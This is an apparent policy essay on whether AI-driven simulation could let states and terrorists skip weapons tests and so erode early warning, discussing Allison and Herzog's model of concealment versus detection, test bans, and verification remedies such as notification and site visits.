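Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, got further in the 1990s. Its attempts to use biological agents failed so completely that the authorities did not recognise them as attacks at the time. In 1993 it tested nerve agent on sheep at a remote Australian ranch. Australian police discovered the test only after the cult attacked the Tokyo underground in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. The cult's failures support Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view of how hard the work is, but its Tokyo attack was deadly even with a crude weapon.

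The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, required no field trial. The FBI attributed them to a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory who had worked with anthrax for decades. If the FBI was right, the attacker had skills that most terrorists lack.

Field trials have therefore never given reliable warning of terrorist attacks, so AI could do little to reduce that warning. The greater danger is that AI will help terrorists make an agent. Arnold and Mauroni argue in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026) that nightmare scenarios have too much influence on unconventional weapons policy. The long record of terrorist failures supports their argument, but nearly all of those failures happened before terrorists had access to capable AI.

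## Would states that could skip tests do so, and how much warning would be lost?

Even a government that trusts its simulations may want a real test, because others also have to believe the weapon works. Other governments have gone without tests they badly needed because they feared what would happen if foreigners detected them. Better simulation reduces what a government loses by skipping a test, but the government still has to weigh its other motives.

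### Reasons to test and reasons to hide

A state that skips tests usually has to convince its own officers first that the weapons work. French commanders have accepted warheads that nobody exploded in their final form, but those warheads are based on tested designs. A new nuclear state has no tested designs, so its officers would have to trust the designers.

Foreign governments are harder to convince. They have little reason to believe a state's announcement that its computers predict a yield of 20 kilotons, but an explosion of that size would appear on their seismometers within minutes. A test also impresses people at home. India celebrates 11 May, the date of its first 1998 tests, as National Technology Day, and Pakistan celebrates 28 May, the date it responded with its own tests.

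Those tests also led the United States to impose sanctions on both countries within weeks, although it had lifted most of them by the end of 2001. States have more to fear from preventive attack. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and attacked Iran in 2025. None of the three countries had exploded a nuclear device, so going without a test did not protect them. Hiding its tests makes a state safer only if it can also hide the rest of the programme.

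The incentive to test openly differs by weapon. A government that displayed a biological weapon would reveal that it had broken a treaty, so it has a strong reason to hide its trials. Long-range missiles are legal for most states, and a test flight also serves as a threat, so states would probably keep flying some of them even if their engineers had nothing left to learn.

A simple rule shows how AI could tip the decision for a first nuclear weapon. Let r be the chance that a tested weapon works, s the chance that an untested one works, and a the chance that a test provokes an attack that ends the programme. Leaving display aside, a government that wants a working weapon should skip the test if

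s > r(1 − a)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that r is 95 per cent and a is 20 per cent, so the right-hand side is 76 per cent. If calculation without AI gives an untested bomb a 60 per cent chance of working, the government should test. If AI raises that chance to 80 per cent, the government should not, even though simulation is still clearly worse than a test.

The answer can change again once the government has hidden several weapons where an enemy cannot destroy them. An attack then becomes much riskier for the attacker, *a* falls, and a test becomes attractive both to check that the weapons work and to display them. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, borrow the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "hiding" for a state that works in secret towards an arsenal it can present as an accomplished fact. Such a state might well test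 a bomb in the end, but foreign governments would get that proof only after they had lost the chance to stop the programme.

### What a test ban would still prevent

A test ban slows new designs only while designers need tests. Suppose a team would take 8 years to develop a warhead with nuclear tests and 20 without them, so that a ban delays it by 12 years. If AI cuts those times to 6 and 10 years, the ban delays it by only 4. (These numbers are invented too.)

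The same improvement makes a ban easier to accept. President Clinton backed a treaty banning nuclear tests of any yield only after the laboratory directors had assured him about the stockpile. A ban therefore restrains a government least when the government is readiest to accept it, because it has less need for tests by then.

A test ban would be a greater burden on states with less test data. It would still deny new measurements to China, which has far fewer test results than the United States, and to newcomers, which have none. Denying these measurements may become the treaty's main technical effect. The ban would also still prevent legal demonstrations, which matter to governments that want others to know what weapons they have.

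If states no longer need tests, the other obstacles to building a weapon matter more, including the need for plutonium or enriched uranium, which simulation cannot replace. Allison and Herzog note that a country can assemble a weapon in small, scattered laboratories, whereas making the nuclear material usually takes large plants or produces detectable emissions. International monitoring has concentrated on the material for that reason. According to the Arms Control Association, in April 2026 France, which chairs the talks among the five recognised nuclear powers, put a moratorium on producing such material for weapons on the agenda alongside the test ban.

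### Two clocks

The question of speed extends beyond test bans. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers connected with Los Alamos, argue that defence planning has relied on a country developing new weapons and defences about as fast as science gives its enemies new options. They expect AI to speed up the arrival of those options much more than the development of weapons and defences.

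The evidence consists of forecasts that an analyst might have made ten or fifteen years earlier. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of predicted structures for the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent. At that rate, predictions would have taken until the 2070s to reach the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Meanwhile, a modest change to a warhead typically takes a decade, and the Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, under construction since 2020, is due in 2031.

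AI also changes the economics of research, according to Generous and colleagues. In their example, six mathematicians, each paid $20,000 a month, look for a new way to break codes. They might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of roughly a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand ideas in minutes for a few hundred dollars, so each AI attempt could be a million times less likely to succeed and the agents would still cost less per success.

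That approach depends on cheap checks, as they acknowledge. If each check cost $10,000, testing a thousand ideas would cost $10 million. AlphaFold also learned from many thousands of protein structures that biologists had already determined by experiment. The second clock will probably run fastest in fields that don't need large tests, and more slowly in warhead design.

They also worry about losing warning, because a country that made a military breakthrough would keep it secret. The absence of announcements therefore doesn't reassure them. They guess that rivals are using AI agents, or soon will, to produce and assess tens of thousands of potential breakthroughs a week. They offer no evidence for that number. They also have an interest in making the threat look large, since they want their own laboratories to have an "AI Factory for Defense Science". Still, they are right that outsiders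 can see far less of a computing project than of a test range.

Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even much more capable AI would bring sudden military dominance. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), he points out that armies lose equipment quickly in a war between strong opponents, so how fast factories can replace it limits what a clever design can achieve. Opponents also adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by answering drones with jamming and simple netting. Nuclear weapons would still deter attacks on a nuclear state's core interests, because no attacker could be confident of destroying all of that state's weapons first. He concludes that the incentives for secrecy are fairly weak.

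His argument is convincing for great powers. A rival that designed a better missile in a month would still need years to build a few hundred, and satellites could watch the factories. The argument is much less reassuring about a state seeking its first few nuclear weapons. Five bombs don't require mass production, and the deterrent effect that Weisiger describes is a reason to want them. Such a state also has the most to fear from early discovery, so it has a strong incentive to keep the work secret.

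### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog have tried to quantify the contest between states that hide nuclear programmes and the agencies that look for them. They present their four-step model as a way to organise the argument, not as a forecast.

The first step is an index of concealment, P, which covers everything that helps a state to build a bomb unnoticed, including AI, simulation software and 3D printing. It starts at 20 and grows along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120:

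P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e⁻ᵍᵗ)

Here t is the time in years and g is the growth rate, which depends on how fast AI improves. The second step is an index of detection, D, which starts at 50, jumps to 55 in year 3 and reaches 59 in year 7. Allison and Herzog chose jumps because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis, as when the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 led to wider inspection powers.

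The third step turns the gap between the indices, P − D, into a probability that someone detects an attempt:

Pr(detection) = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^[0.4(P − D)])

The 0.1 means that there is always at least a 10 per cent chance of discovery, through a defector for instance. (An earlier formula in the same paper has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make detection more likely as concealment improved. That must be a slip.) The probability changes very quickly near the point where the two indices are equal:

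| P − D | Chance of detection |
| --- | --- |
| −30 (the starting point) | almost 100% |
| −10 | 98% |
| 0 | 55% |
| +10 | 12% |
| +30 | 10% |

The last step adds up the attempts that escape over ten years:

R = ∫₀¹⁰ λ × [1 − Pr(detection)] dt

λ is the rate of secret attempts, which Allison and Herzog set at 0.05 a year. They reasoned that about ten advanced states could build a bomb but have not, and gave each a 0.5 per cent chance per year of trying in secret. R is therefore an expected number of undetected attempts, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻ᴿ.

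| AI progress | Initial doubling time of P | P overtakes D | Expected undetected attempts in ten years | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 3 years | year 6.3 | 0.17 | 16% |
| Medium | 25 months | year 4.4 | 0.26 | 23% |
| Fast | 7 months | year 1.1 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Fast, and easier hiding invites more attempts | 7 months | year 1.1 | 1.44 | 76% |

A short calculation nearly reproduces the first three results. Detection is almost certain until P overtakes D, and soon afterwards it falls to about 10 per cent. From then on, 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 attempts a year go undetected. In the slow case this lasts for 3.7 years, which gives 3.7 × 0.045, or about 0.17, undetected attempts.

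By the same arithmetic, the total cannot exceed 0.05 × 10 × 0.9 = 0.45, which it would reach if concealment were far ahead from the first day. The fast result is already 0.40, so even faster AI could hardly raise it. AI does not affect this limit, which comes from the assumed rate of attempts and the assumed 10 per cent floor.

The fourth row is so much higher because the rate λ is no longer constant. Allison and Herzog assume that more states will try once hiding becomes easy, so they make λ rise steeply at a gap of around 40 points, towards four times its original value. (Integrating the printed equations gives a total nearer 1.3 than 1.44, but this barely affects the argument.) The increase from 0.40 therefore depends on a guess about politics, and they say they chose these numbers for "plausibility rather than precedent". The guess makes no difference in the slow case, where the gap never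 gets that wide, and raises the medium result only to 0.36.

### Taking away the test signature

Losing the visible traces of tests would lower D in this model. Suppose that it takes 10 points off D from the start and changes nothing else. The equations then give roughly these results:

| AI progress | Undetected attempts, original D | With D lower by 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.17 | 0.24 |
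| Medium | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Fast | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The loss of warning matters most if AI improves slowly, because detection would otherwise have stayed ahead of concealment for years. If AI improves quickly, concealment overtakes detection early anyway, so little warning is lost.

But nobody knows whether the right number is 10 points, or 1, or 20, because the index has no unit and nobody has measured what a seismic network or a missile-tracking radar adds to it. The number may be small for nuclear explosions, since intelligence agencies usually knew something about a programme before its first test. They learned more about the quality of the bomb from an explosion, but the model doesn't include that. The model also counts only whether an attempt escapes discovery. It treats finding a programme five years before the first bomb the same as finding it a week before, although only the earlier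 discovery leaves time for diplomacy.

Some results follow from the starting assumptions. D stops at 59 while P climbs towards 120, so concealment must eventually succeed, and the speed of AI affects only when. At the start, only about one attempt in 180,000 would escape detection. That is hard to believe, because Allison and Herzog themselves describe a weapon's final assembly as difficult to observe, and they fitted the curve to an inspection standard of about 90 per cent detection.

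They also support their rate of attempts with a historical count of four secret programmes that came to light between 1991 and 2024, two of which had begun earlier. This count leaves out any programmes that were never discovered. Nor does every attempt produce a working bomb, since a state can hide its work and still fail for lack of skill or material.

The link between AI and concealment is equally uncertain. The seven-month doubling time in the fast case is based on measures of AI capability, and doubling that capability does not make an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide. AI also helps the searchers, who already use it to distinguish earthquakes from explosions and to look for suspicious purchases in trade records. In the basic scenarios, the searchers improve at the same rate however fast AI advances. Allison and Herzog justify this by saying that agencies adopt new tools slowly.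 That is true of many agencies, but an intelligence service in a hurry could move faster than an international inspectorate.

### Getting some of the warning back

Allison and Herzog model one remedy, a crash programme to improve detection, which raises D by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6 and sharpens the detection curve. The programme might include heat-sensing satellites or software that combines many kinds of evidence. Undetected attempts fall from 0.17 to almost zero in the slow case and from 0.26 to 0.13 in the medium one, but only from 0.40 to 0.39 in the fast one.

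The slow case is only a partial success. After ten years P is about 80 and D is 82, so concealment would move ahead about four months after the calculation ends. The programme gives governments time, which they could use for further upgrades. Allison and Herzog find that when AI is improving quickly, bringing an upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size. They propose a standing initiative involving governments, inspectorates and technology companies, so that upgrades no longer have to wait for a crisis.

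Reducing states' desire for a bomb helps however fast AI advances. If states attempt to build one at a constant rate, halving that rate halves the result in every scenario, including the fast one, where the new sensors make almost no difference. Allison and Herzog suggest security guarantees for states that feel threatened. These are much harder to achieve than to write down, because their value depends on whether the guarantor can be trusted to keep its word.

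Notification would require less of governments than either. They could announce subcritical and large hydrodynamic experiments in advance, as the United States and Russia have done with long-range missile launches. Other states could then check the announcements against their sensor records and look for unannounced events. This would do little about a state hiding its whole programme, which would announce nothing. Notification is better suited to the dispute between the United States and China, where both sides admit to having weapons and disagree about what happened at a known site.

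Visits to nuclear sites would go further, and there is a precedent. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists travelled to each other's test sites and measured a nuclear explosion at each. In October 2026 CNN reported that the United States and China had discussed reciprocal visits to American national laboratories and their Chinese equivalents. China had raised the idea first, according to the Reuters summary of CNN's report in AsiaOne's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, CNN reports* (2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

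Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 9 October that the reports did not match the facts, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中美是否将互访核设施？* (2026). The same day, senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association that they had not proposed any visits. The denials leave open whether the Americans had proposed them.

Talks of some kind may still follow. On 19 November 2026, after a meeting in Shenzhen, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their statement contained no steps to limit arsenals or manage risks, but that Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual condition that the other two countries first make deep cuts in their arsenals.

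If visits take place, they could make a test ban easier to check but would do little to reveal design work that no longer needs tests. At a test site, instruments left near the tunnels could detect explosions far too small for distant stations to pick up. A tour of a weapons laboratory would confirm that it has a supercomputer but would not show visitors what it is calculating.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist, and James McKeon write that technology has sometimes limited nuclear verification, but that the main obstacles have been political, both at home and abroad. They expect the same to be true of verifying any agreement to limit AI.

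Limits on what AI will help with are the newest remedy and perhaps the easiest to evade. Companies can train their models to refuse questions about weapons, and governments can control the export of the most capable models. Allison and Herzog want export rules to cover models that anyone can download and adapt. Generous and colleagues are pessimistic, because people keep finding ways round the safeguards, downloadable models are not far behind the best commercial ones, and no country controls what others release. It is also hard to remove only the dangerous skills, because weapons designers need the same mathematics, physics and programming that companies want their models to be good at.

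Such limits would probably hinder a small group or a poor state more than a country with its own AI industry. Governments have firmer control over AI models trained on their own classified test results, but such a model may contain much of what they learned from those tests, in a file small enough to steal.
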